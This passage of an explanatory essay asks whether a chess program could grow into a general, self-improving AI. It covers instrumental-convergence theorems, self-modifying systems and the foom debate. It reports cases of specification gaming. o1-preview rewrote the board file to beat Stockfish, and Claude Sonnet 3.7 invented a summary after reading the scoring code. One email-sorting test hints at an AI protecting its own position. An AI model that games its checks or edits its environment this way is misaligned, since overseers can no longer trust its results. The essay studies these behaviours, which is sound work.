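U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ,

with one term for the final state of each region, and the agent follows whichever feasible plan makes the total highest.

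Suppose people live in a region H that the agent does not care about, meaning that H's term in the sum is the same whatever happens there. Some actions in H may produce resources that the agent can use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if it includes such an action and leads to no net loss of resources, though it may need some to start. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually produce as much energy as it took to build them.

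They proved three theorems about H:

- If a cheap lunch in H is compatible with some optimal plan, at least one optimal plan includes an action that produces resources in H. Another optimal plan may still leave H alone.
- Let u be the most that the agent can achieve outside H with no additional resources. If a cheap lunch in H pays for a plan that achieves more than u, every optimal plan takes resources from H.
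- Suppose that the agent does care about H, but that the best and worst states of H differ by no more than Δu in its utility. Every optimal plan still takes resources from H if they pay for a plan worth more than u + Δu elsewhere.

To apply this to chess, suppose that the final state includes a tally of wins, and that the robot can win 10,000 games without H and 12,000 with H's electricity. A robot that is indifferent to H will use the electricity. So will a robot that values differences in the state of H at no more than 1,500 wins, because it gains 2,000 by using the electricity. If those differences could be worth as much as 3,000 wins, the theorem does not apply, and the outcome depends on the details.

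The theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something from H. To show how much it might take, Benson-Tilsen and Soares described a toy world, the "Bit Universe". Each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently leaves an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

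Suppose the agent values a region containing 000 and doesn't care about H, which contains 101. Its best plan is to burn all three cells of H and use the energy to change the other region to 111, which leaves H as XXX. It does this even if the pattern in H mattered to whoever lived there. As long as enough 0s elsewhere need changing, the agent burns every cell of H or all but one. If it does care about H, it still changes the region, turning what it can into 1s, burning cells where the energy is worth more elsewhere, and leaving at most one 0.

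In the model, two hopeful replies to Omohundro hold only under certain conditions. One is that intelligent machines would find trade more profitable than theft. The model's agent trades as long as trade brings in more than force does, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought reasonable to expect only if the machine was not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. The other is that space holds so many resources that a powerful machine would ignore the Earth. The agent takes resources from both places unless taking those on Earth would use up more than it gained.

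Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find their theorems trivial. They also acknowledged the model's limits. Its agent always finds the best plan, which requires something close to omniscience, so the theorems do not show when a limited program would find such plans. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model has no off switch. They could represent the agent's death only crudely, by stipulating that certain states of the world leave it with no actions. The theorems therefore support Omohundro's claims about resources much better than his claims about off switches.

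A chess engine does not satisfy the theorems' conditions, which require an action in H that produces resources. A program whose only outputs are chess moves has no such action.

### The objection from the search space

The critic from Utrecht's Responsible Intelligent Systems project reached a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that a chess program strictly has no goals. The goal of winning belongs to people, who define the set of positions and the method for searching it, whether the program uses neural networks or hand-written rules. The critic was willing to speak of the program's "goal" for convenience, but only within the search space. A goal defined over chess positions gives no value, high or low, to torturing grandmasters, because torture is not a position. Omohundro's logic, by contrast, would allow a program to torture them if that helped it to win.

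One could reply that the designers might include real-world actions in the program's search. The critic called this begging the question. If people teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, they should expect it to kill its opponent.

The objection succeeds for existing engines, since even an infinitely fast Stockfish would only search every line to the end of the game and return a perfect move. The charge of begging the question is also fair if Omohundro meant to show how a chess program becomes a dangerous agent. But accepting the drone example means accepting his conditional claim about systems that can already act in the world. The drone's builders gave it the ability to kill for one purpose, and the goal of winning at chess gave it another use for that ability.

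The critic doubted that a fully general search space could be manageable, since it would have to be infinite in so many dimensions. Language models have weakened that doubt, because a model that can type commands into a computer has an enormous range of possible actions that nobody had to list in advance.

### Winning by crashing the opponent

The objection also assumes that a program searches the space its designers had in mind, but designers can be wrong about what it searches. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects examples from artificial evolution, a method that varies programs at random and keeps the ones that score best. One program played five-in-a-row on a board without edges and won games by placing a piece extremely far from all the others. The opposing programs enlarged their internal boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory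 and crashed, so the evolved program won by default.

Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the stated objective in a way its author did not intend. The player could output the distant move, and the scoring counted a crash as a win. Evolution kept programs that made such moves because they won more often, so the player needed no concept of memory or crashing.

The Utrecht critic's phrase "impossible by definition" is therefore too strong. A program's moves can disable another program if they have side effects on the computer. Whether they do depends on the particular software, not on the definition of the game.

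AlphaZero's fixed board and fixed list of moves leave far less room for such effects than a board without edges, though they may leave some. If a certain sequence of legal moves had triggered a bug in DeepMind's rules code and made it record a win, self-play would have taught the network to aim for that sequence. The program might then have played strange openings, but it would still have had no motive to stop anyone from switching it off, because training can reinforce only the accidents that happen during training.

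Omohundro had foreseen a deliberate form of the same problem. A chess robot will keep a count of its wins in memory. If its utility function is to maximise that count, the robot can raise the number without playing chess. He compared this to a rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own pleasure centre. His remedy was to define the goal by what the designers want to happen in the world. This is difficult because even "win the game" can be interpreted in a way its author did not intend.

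### Language models told to beat Stockfish

In early 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, asked general-purpose language models to beat Stockfish. The models played Black and entered their moves by running commands on a computer, as Fortune (2025) reported. The same computer held the game's files. Each model also had a "scratchpad" where it could reason before acting, according to TIME, which saw the study before publication. Stockfish was much stronger than any of the models, so a model that played normally was almost certain to lose.

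In one game, o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, was losing. It wrote in its scratchpad that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that recorded where the pieces stood to give itself a dominant position, and Stockfish resigned. Other attempts involved replacing the game's scripts or using Stockfish to choose moves.

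Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February 2025. TIME gave these results:

| Model | Attempts to hack the game without a hint | Successful hacks |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 37% of trials | 6% of trials |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 11% of trials | None |
| o1 and o3-mini (OpenAI) | None | None |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | None; they tried only after a hint | Not reported |
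| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | None | Not reported |

The percentages are approximate. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's executive director, warned that developers change their models without telling users, so the same test might give different results a month later. This may have happened during the project. The rate at which o1-preview hacked dropped after preliminary trials, possibly because OpenAI had tightened the model's restrictions, and Palisade then left those trials out. R1's success rate is probably an underestimate, because heavy demand made DeepSeek's service unreliable and the model had less time to think.

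Ladish blamed the behaviour on reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving hard problems by trial and error. "You train them to be relentless", he told TIME. The results only partly support this explanation. Both models that hacked without a hint were reasoning models trained this way, but o1 and o3-mini, newer reasoning models from OpenAI, never hacked. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, suspected that OpenAI had added further restrictions. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it had blocked this particular trick or made the models more honest in general.

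The wording of the task probably mattered too. The Decoder reported that o1-preview was told to "win against a powerful chess engine", and that the researchers thought the word "powerful" alone may have been enough to make it start manipulating files.

López reports in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* that Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected to the word "cheating". Bergstrom called it wildly anthropomorphic to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it uses the moves available to it, which here included rewriting the board. López added that the researchers had not properly told the models to keep to legal moves. If a model broke the rules after such an instruction, he wrote, that would be a real alignment problem, meaning a failure to make an AI system act as its makers intend. He also denied that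 the models were conscious, which TIME had not claimed.

Bergstrom has a point about the circumstances. A programmer who wants to check that Stockfish resigns at the right moment might edit the same file, and nobody would call that cheating. A model with access to everything on the computer and an order to win might reasonably treat the job as a puzzle about the computer. But these models know the rules of chess, and most of them kept playing under the same instructions. The note in o1-preview's scratchpad distinguishes winning from winning fairly, though it can also be read as an honest conclusion that the task did not call for fairness.

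Whether a program will act outside its game does not depend on what we call it. By Bergstrom's own description, rewriting the board was one of the available actions. Palisade had connected a general system to a computer and given it a game to win, much as the Utrecht critic imagined teaching chess to a drone. In about a third of the trials, o1-preview tried to use its other abilities to win.

### Newer models and other tasks

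*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) lists OpenAI's later model o3 among the models that edited the game. The paper also points out that Palisade's design put honesty in conflict with success, because a model that could not beat Stockfish had to either hack or lose.

A small follow-up experiment let newer models give up points for a hint that showed the best move. The researchers adapted Palisade's environment for o3, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and added a simpler game, a large version of tic-tac-toe. A model gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a loss. The researchers varied the deduction for a hint. When the deduction was small, the models mostly took hints. As it rose, they hacked more often. At 11 points, when even a win with one hint would leave a model no better off than a loss, they almost never took one. Gemini 3 Pro was the most likely to hack and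 GPT-5 the least.

These models weighed costs against benefits, as Omohundro's robot does, but they did not behave like agents that cared only about points. Hacking was free, so such an agent would have hacked however much the legitimate route cost, unless it expected the hack to fail. The models often paid for a legitimate route instead, perhaps because they had some reluctance to cheat. The two-week experiment included only 20 runs of each model at each price, and it could not establish the models' motives.

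In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) considered the chess test a toy example and looked for the same behaviour in eight other settings, five of which involved no programming. In one, a model had to summarise a set of articles, but one article's file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of the missing article.

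Every leading model tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least often. These models date from about 2025, and the rates may differ for their successors.

The study supports Ladish's explanation better than the chess results did. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, in one case combined with another training method. The second model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. For example, if the first model had gamed its tasks in 20% of cases, the second would have done so in 26% to 54%. The increase averaged 301% on programming tasks and 43% on the others, perhaps because much of the training consisted of programming.

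They also ran the kind of test López had asked for. Telling a model not to exploit particular features of its environment reduced the gaming substantially but did not end it. Missing instructions therefore cannot explain all of the behaviour. However, this result comes from other tasks and does not show what o1-preview would have done with a clearer prompt.

Another of the eight settings comes close to Omohundro's claim about self-protection. A model sorted a user's email, and a colleague's message recommended replacing the user's email assistant with a better one. The researchers measured how much more often the model told the user to ignore this message than a similar one about replacing a different assistant. They interpreted the difference as a sign that the model was trying to keep a high rating. A model that dismissed the message for that reason would be protecting its position as a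 means to something else, as in Omohundro's argument, but on a very small scale.

The models that edited the chessboard had been trained on huge quantities of text and code, not developed from a game-playing program. They could already write programs and operate a computer when somebody gave them a game to win.

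## Can a game-playing program redesign itself?

Unlike those models, the chess program in the story cannot write software at the start, but it is supposed to rewrite its own code. People use the term "self-improving" for three different processes.

### Three kinds of self-modification

A program that adjusts its weights changes numbers inside a fixed design. When AlphaZero learned chess through self-play, it changed only the numbers in its network.

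In design search, a program tests designs from a range that people have defined. A chess developer might have a program test networks of 10, 20 and 40 layers, each with several rules for skipping unpromising moves, and keep the combination that wins the most games. The program can only return a combination of the options it was given. A newer kind of layer made AlphaGo Zero stronger, but a design search could have found it only if somebody had included it among the options.

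In self-rewriting, a program changes the code it uses to improve itself. No chess engine does this. A version of AlphaZero would be doing it if, after each training run, it devised a better loss formula and used it to train a successor, which then revised the training procedure again. Of the three processes, only self-rewriting could produce the recursive self-improvement that the superintelligence scenario depends on.

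### Chess skill and programming skill

Anyone who wants to change Stockfish must write a patch, a small alteration to its code. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* tells contributors to install a compiler for the programming language C++ and a tool for tracking versions of code. They must submit each idea as a separate test, and the maintainers may still reject a patch that passes if it makes the program too complicated. This work requires programming, ideas about why the program goes wrong, and judgement about evidence.

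Playing better chess does not make an engine better at redesigning itself. If a patch adds 100 Elo points to Stockfish, the new version still cannot write patches, just as the old one could not.

A stronger engine can help its developers by producing better training data. Stockfish's developers trained its first neural network, in 2020, on evaluations from the engine's own searches. A better search can therefore lead to a better network, which in turn improves the search. AlphaZero's training has a similar loop. But both loops only adjust the network's weights, and people still write the code that runs them.

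Self-improvement can compound only if a program gets better at the skill it uses to improve itself. A program that gets better at programming might meet this condition, but one that gets better at chess does not, unless chess skill somehow carries over to programming.

### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat tried to build a program that could improve its own methods. His program AM (1976) explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, rules of thumb that suggested which topics to investigate and which results were interesting. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalled that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

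AM could invent concepts but not good new heuristics, so its old rules became less useful as it moved into new areas. Lenat's *EURISKO* described a successor intended to overcome this. EURISKO treated heuristics as one more subject to explore, so its rules could create and alter other rules. In its best-known success, Lenat won a national tournament of a science-fiction war game in 1981 with a fleet that he and EURISKO had designed together. He gave himself about 60% of the credit.

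Discovering heuristics turned out to be much harder than discovering mathematics. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, traced the difference to the programming language, Lisp. AM made small changes to short pieces of Lisp code, and in Lisp a small change to one mathematical idea often gives another. For example, a short function tests whether two lists are identical. Deleting one of its comparisons makes it test whether they have the same length, which is a step towards the idea of number. Heuristics were long pieces of code, and similar changes to them almost always produced useless rules. Small changes made sense more often in a new language for heuristics, but Lenat had to design that language himself.

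Some of EURISKO's rules also cheated. One earned almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Because the rules could alter EURISKO's code, including any safeguard written there, Lenat blocked them from changing part of the code. He later turned to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

### The Gödel machine

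In *Gödel Machines*, a report first issued in 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite would increase its utility. It starts with a utility function chosen by the user and with axioms describing its hardware, its initial code and what it knows about its surroundings. A proof searcher works systematically through possible proofs to find a useful rewrite, which the machine then carries out. In his overview *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber points out that such a rewrite could even destroy the proof searcher.

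The proof must also show that making the change now is better than continuing to search for a different one. Schmidhuber concluded that the machine could not get stuck with a design that was merely better than similar designs.

Two of Stockfish's shortcuts show how demanding this requirement is. Alpha-beta pruning would be a good candidate for a Gödel machine to adopt, because one can prove that it chooses a move as good as full minimax would, usually with far less work. Stockfish's assumption that a player always has a move better than passing is a harder case. It is sometimes false, but it makes the engine stronger because the time it saves matters more than the occasional mistake. To prove that the assumption helps, the machine would have to work out its effect on all future games, including games against opponents it knows nothing about. Stockfish's developers can instead have the engine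 play thousands of games and count the results.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible way to build a Gödel machine before powerful language-model agents appeared. Even the systems researchers have built with such agents mostly replace the proof with a test.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple agent that writes and runs code. It consisted of a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a Python program that gave the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent could rewrite the Python program but not the model.

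The system ran for 80 rounds and kept an archive of agents. In each round it picked a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code. This produced a new agent, which the system tested on programming tasks and added to the archive if it could still edit code. Agents with poor scores could stay, because a later round might build something useful on them. Two of the steps that led to the best agent temporarily lowered the score.

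On SWE-bench, which involves fixing real software projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which mostly involves writing new code in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gained more precise editing tools and began making several attempts at a problem, using a language model to pick the best one.

The best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the run. Its lower score on the full set suggests part of the earlier gain came from selecting an agent that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

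Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. The agents it produced improved at first, but progress soon slowed. This is direct evidence that the modified agents had become better at making further modifications. The improvements also worked with other language models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original Python program solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, and the improved one solved 59.5%.

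The language model, the benchmarks and the procedure for choosing parents all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model limits what the system can achieve. They suggest letting a future version retrain the model, which they did not attempt because of the computing it would require. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the resulting agent still performed worse than the best proprietary ones.

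The researchers chose programming because an agent that modifies itself is doing a programming task. They therefore assume that an agent that scores better on coding benchmarks will also be better at changing its own code. A similar assumption would fail if they scored each agent by the Elo rating of its chess engine, because an agent could inherit an excellent engine and be terrible at editing code. The system might keep choosing that agent as a parent because its engine won games, but its chess strength would not help it write a better successor.

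### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May, improves programs other than itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of candidate programs. A language model writes altered versions of some of the better ones, and an evaluator scores the new versions. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* that the user provides a problem description, the scoring code and a working initial program.

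AlphaEvolve reportedly found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. It also sped up an important piece of code used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The total saving is much smaller because that code probably took up only about a twentieth of the training time.

Gemini also writes AlphaEvolve's suggestions, so AlphaEvolve has helped in a small way to produce its own successor. But finishing the same training 1% sooner does not make Gemini a better programmer. Google could use the saved time to train Gemini further, but any improvement would depend on that extra training. AlphaEvolve did not rewrite its own procedure for choosing and altering programs in any of these cases.

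People also had to work out what AlphaEvolve should aim for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using it for mathematics spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. Setting the aim would be easier in chess, where an evaluator can count wins.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that by May 2026, algorithms the system had optimised were in use across critical parts of Google's infrastructure. These are practical gains, but they come from design search, and people choose each problem and decide how to score it.

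### Successors in 2026

Researchers have since tried to remove some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's whole family of descendants performs. Suppose agent A solves 40% of its tasks but its modified copies average 30%, while agent B solves 35% and its copies average 45%. A search based on descendants' scores would choose B, while one based only on the agents' own scores would choose A.

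A program can do a task well without being good at improving itself. This gap can matter even when the task is programming, and the gap between playing chess and programming is much wider.

The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which creates and changes its tools while it works on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit even the procedure they use to modify themselves, and have achieved gains in more than one field. This makes them closer to full self-rewriting than the Darwin Gödel Machine is. But they are coding agents built on language models, not game programs that have learned to code.

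Other developers use agents to improve separate AI models. Fortune (2026) reported on autoresearch, a tool associated with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, said he left it running overnight on a model that used company data, and that it ran 37 experiments and improved performance by 19%. The experiments improved his company's model, not the agent that ran them.

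### Language models as chess programmers

General-purpose models can now help with the programming that chess engines cannot do for themselves. In July 2025, Srdja Matovic wrote in the forum discussion *ChatGPT usage in computer chess* that a language model could not yet contribute to Stockfish, because nobody had built a system to let it study the engine, form ideas and test them over thousands of games. He thought such a system was possible.

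Jost Triller, another chess programmer, replied that he was already working on one. A language model had proposed roughly 500 patches, and three had passed Stockfish's short test, in which the engine plays fast games. In August one patch also passed the long test, which uses slower games. Over 321,012 games the patched version won 82,891, lost 81,995 and drew the rest. It scored 50.14% of the points, a gain of about 1 Elo point.

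The gain is small. Stockfish 18 was up to 46 points stronger than Stockfish 17, though many successful patches by human developers add only 1 or 2 points. Triller said that people also work by trial and error but succeed more often. The model also relied on Triller, who had written the scripts that handled its patches and who submitted the promising ones to Stockfish's official tests by hand.

Language models have achieved much larger gains with older or weaker engines. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to know how well modern software would play on a computer from 1995. He had Claude add modern techniques to Crafty, an engine from 1996, and adapt Stockfish to the old machine. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic researcher tunes chess software* gives these approximate ratings:

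| Engine on the 1995 computer | Time per move | Elo before changes | Elo after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty | 10 seconds | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Adapted Stockfish | 1 second | 2,500 | 2,850 |
| Adapted Stockfish | 10 seconds | 3,000 | 3,100 |

The original Crafty reached only 2,600 on a modern processor, so the new techniques helped it more than the faster hardware did. But people had already invented those techniques, and Claude's job was to fit them into an old program. The work on Stockfish made it faster on a computer its developers had not designed it for, but did not make the current version stronger on current machines.

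The ratings are also rough. Tom's Hardware puts modern Stockfish at about 3,300, while Hackaday's *Pitting A Modern Chess Engine On A Pentium PC* (2026) gives about 3,700.

Coding agents can also build engines from scratch. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate*, report on 34 engines that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex built in 17 main programming languages, without anyone supplying chess knowledge. The agents produced a working engine in every language, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The strongest engines reached 1,900 to 2,100 Elo, more than 1,000 points below Stockfish. A typical first version in a common language cost $2 to $30.

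The agents were much worse at judging their own work. They overestimated their engines' strength by 200 to 1,100 rating points because they played too few test games and allowed too little time for each one. An engine rated 1,000 points below its opponent should score only about 3 points in 1,000 games, so errors of this size can make a hopeless engine look competitive. The agents used these estimates to decide which changes to keep and when to stop. Acher and Jézéquel concluded that agents still need human help to measure strength reliably. They also found that a few engines called an existing chess library instead of working out the moves themselves.

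Much stronger results may be possible when a person directs the work. In *YATT*, another forum discussion, Matovic passed on a June 2026 report about Sable, an engine that its developer said he had built in a week with AI help. He estimated its rating at about 3,200. Matovic called this the "Centaur phase" of programming, in which people and AI systems work together, and wondered how long it would be before autonomous agents took over.

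A language model can therefore redesign a chess engine, and an agent built on a language model can rewrite parts of its own code. But these are separate achievements. Sable cannot write C++, and building it did not retrain the language model that helped.

### Could the chess robot learn to program?

A defender of the story could reply, following Omohundro, that the rational chess robot would learn programming because programming would help it win. In the earlier example, the robot played 2,000 games a year and expected to win 10,000 over ten years. Suppose it spends the first year learning to program instead of playing, then uses that skill to raise its share of wins from 50% to 70%. It would win 1,400 games in each of the remaining nine years, or 12,600 in total. The year of study is worthwhile if it raises the robot's share of wins above about 56%.

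This is a good argument about the robot's motives, but it assumes a great deal about the robot's abilities. The robot has to know that it is a program and that it can learn programming. It must then learn this subject, which has little to do with chess, well enough to improve on its makers' work. A system that can do this is already general, even if its only goal is chess. The reply explains why such a system might apply its general ability to its own code, but not how a narrow system would acquire that ability. AlphaZero would also win more games with better training code, but that doesn't make it want to learn programming or give it a way to do so.

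A program could, in principle, improve without understanding its code. Biological evolution produced human intelligence through variation and selection, and software could make random changes to a chess engine and keep those that help it win more games. But random changes to complex rules are rarely useful, as EURISKO showed. Even when a language model that could program wrote the changes, only three of about 500 patches passed Stockfish's first test.

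Selecting for wins would also favour better chess engines rather than better ways of changing them. If the code that made the changes could also be changed, a version that made better changes might eventually have stronger descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is designed to detect this delayed benefit, but its agents can already write code. Random changes to a chess engine would first have to produce that ability, and selecting for wins would give little reward for the early steps towards it.

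## Can skill at a game turn into general ability?

In the third step of the story, the program goes from playing chess well to being generally capable. DeepMind described AlphaZero's learning algorithm as general, which makes this step sound easier than it is.

### One method, three separate players

An algorithm can learn many games without producing a single player that can play them all. Silver and colleagues used the same network design and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. They adjusted only the random noise that makes training games more varied, scaling it to the usual number of legal moves in each game. But each game had its own network, and none could play the other two. The chess network cannot even take in a Go position, because its input grids are 8 by 8 and a Go board has 19 by 19 points.

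People also made the method more general. AlphaGo Zero relied on the symmetry of Go, where rotating or reflecting a position produces an equivalent one. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forward, so DeepMind's researchers removed the assumption from AlphaZero. They also had the network predict the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess has draws.

The method needs a way to predict the result of each action, a clear reward, and a very large number of quick trials. Board games provide all three. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training. If each trial took a day, as it might for someone learning to run a shop, that many trials would take about 120,000 years. A shop also has no complete list of legal moves, and its owner may not be able to say exactly what counts as winning.

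### MuZero learns what its moves lead to

DeepMind's later program MuZero relaxed the first of these requirements. When AlphaZero's search considers a move, code that people wrote works out the resulting position. MuZero's search uses a learned substitute, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide into three functions:

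- s⁰ = h(observations) turns what the program has seen, such as the board or the screen of a video game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
- (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ) predicts move probabilities and a value from a hidden state, much as AlphaZero's network does from a position.

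To consider a pawn move and a reply, the search applies g twice without using the rules. In training, the program takes a position from a game it has played and the five moves that followed. It applies g to those moves and compares its predictions at each step with the rewards it received, the value of what came later, and the share of the search's visits that went to each move. It adjusts h, g and f together to reduce the errors.

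MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. The same method also learned 57 Atari video games, with a median score about 20 times that of a human tester. It beat R2D2, the previous record holder, on 42 of them.

MuZero still needed a reward and an enormous number of trials. The record-setting Atari version used 20 billion frames of play, or more than ten years at 60 frames a second. A more data-efficient version used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play. Looking ahead also helped much less in Atari than in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the learned model was less accurate in Atari. They hoped the method would eventually be useful for real-world problems that have no perfect simulator.

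MuZero's hidden state needs to contain only what helps to predict rewards, values and good moves. It doesn't have to correspond to the board, and it can leave out a lot of irrelevant detail. But for the same reason, training doesn't lead MuZero to represent anything that doesn't affect its score, such as the electricity supply in games where the power never failed.

### The 2017 exchange over AlphaGo Zero

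Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was important evidence about general AI even though it played only Go. Since 2008 he had been debating the economist Robin Hanson about whether one AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. They disagreed partly about where broad ability comes from. Hanson emphasised accumulated knowledge and many specialised components, while Yudkowsky emphasised "architecture", the basic design of the system that learns.

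In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and played better. Its design was also simpler than that of earlier versions, using one network instead of two. He read Hanson's view as implying that a single laboratory could not get so far ahead without components from many other companies. Computer Go had also gone from never seriously challenging a professional to playing far beyond human level in about two years, without any program redesigning itself.

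He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. He replied that people had the same closed system and still took centuries to develop their skill at it. He also conceded that AlphaGo Zero "clearly isn't a general AI" and lacked whatever makes humans more general. But he argued that if broad ability required slow progress in one field after another, progress in Go should not have looked like this.

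Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool that was superhuman at a specific job. Computer science already had many such tools. Programs sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, predicts better than people in many cases. Together, these tools had come nowhere near human-level general ability. In Hanson's experience, people solve most practical problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and the main difficulty is managing the complexity. He expected one more tool to leave this difficulty in place, though he agreed that neither side could easily prove the other wrong.

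The two were partly arguing about different quantities. Yudkowsky had shown that progress in one field could be very fast and need no human knowledge of that field. Hanson was asking about ability averaged over tasks as varied as those in the world economy, and skill at a single game is weak evidence about that average. A sorting program also uses nothing people know about sorting by hand, and nobody regards it as a step towards general intelligence. Unlike a sorting program, though, AlphaGo Zero learns, and DeepMind soon used almost the same learning method for chess and shogi, and then for Atari games. That makes AlphaGo Zero somewhat better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than Hanson allowed.

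### How generality arrived

Large language models, the first widely used general systems, fit neither Yudkowsky's nor Hanson's expectations well. Their fairly simple design works for many tasks, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. However, they became general by learning from an enormous amount of human writing on nearly every subject, whereas AlphaGo Zero had improved by discarding what people knew about Go. This dependence on human knowledge fits better with Hanson, who had predicted that the abilities of future superintelligences would "come mainly from vast mental content and computational resources".

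*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the predictions the two made between 2008 and 2013, judges that Hanson did slightly better overall. It favours Yudkowsky on Cyc, Lenat's common-sense database, which Hanson had thought promising and Yudkowsky had called mostly bogus. It favours Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that, with the right algorithms, a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996. But the rise of neural networks after 2012 depended on running older methods on far more hardware, and the computing power used for training doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020.

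The review also favours Hanson on whether an improvement to one AI system would help with others. Yudkowsky had expected designs to remain so different that improvements would mostly help only the systems they were made for. Instead, most developers adopted the same kind of network, the transformer, so a better transformer can help with speech, text and images. The review's author had to choose which predictions to count, and says that other readers might weigh the topics differently.

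In a later discussion, Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than his own view was, because systems that generalise had needed such simple designs. But he could now also imagine developers scaling up a system to human level or somewhat beyond it without recursive self-improvement, which he had once thought necessary. He therefore found it more plausible that people might spend some time with such systems before any "foom" began.

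So the third step of the chess story can happen without the second, though developers achieved it by training on broad data rather than a game.

### The first-step objection

Philosophers and computer scientists had warned for decades against treating success at a game as progress towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus surveyed AI for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), described a recurring pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty.

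Chess was one of Dreyfus's main examples. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a reduced board. The next year Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Simon then wrote a chess program with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, and commentators soon described machines that could play a good game. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat that program in 35 moves. Dreyfus reported that nine years of work since Los Alamos seemed to have produced only a machine that played poorly on a full-sized board instead of a small one.

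Dreyfus found the same pattern in automatic translation. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five American government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research over the next ten years without getting good translations. He quoted the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who explained that the researchers had quickly solved many problems, but only the simplest ones. If the remaining problems are of a different kind, the number already solved doesn't show how much work is left.

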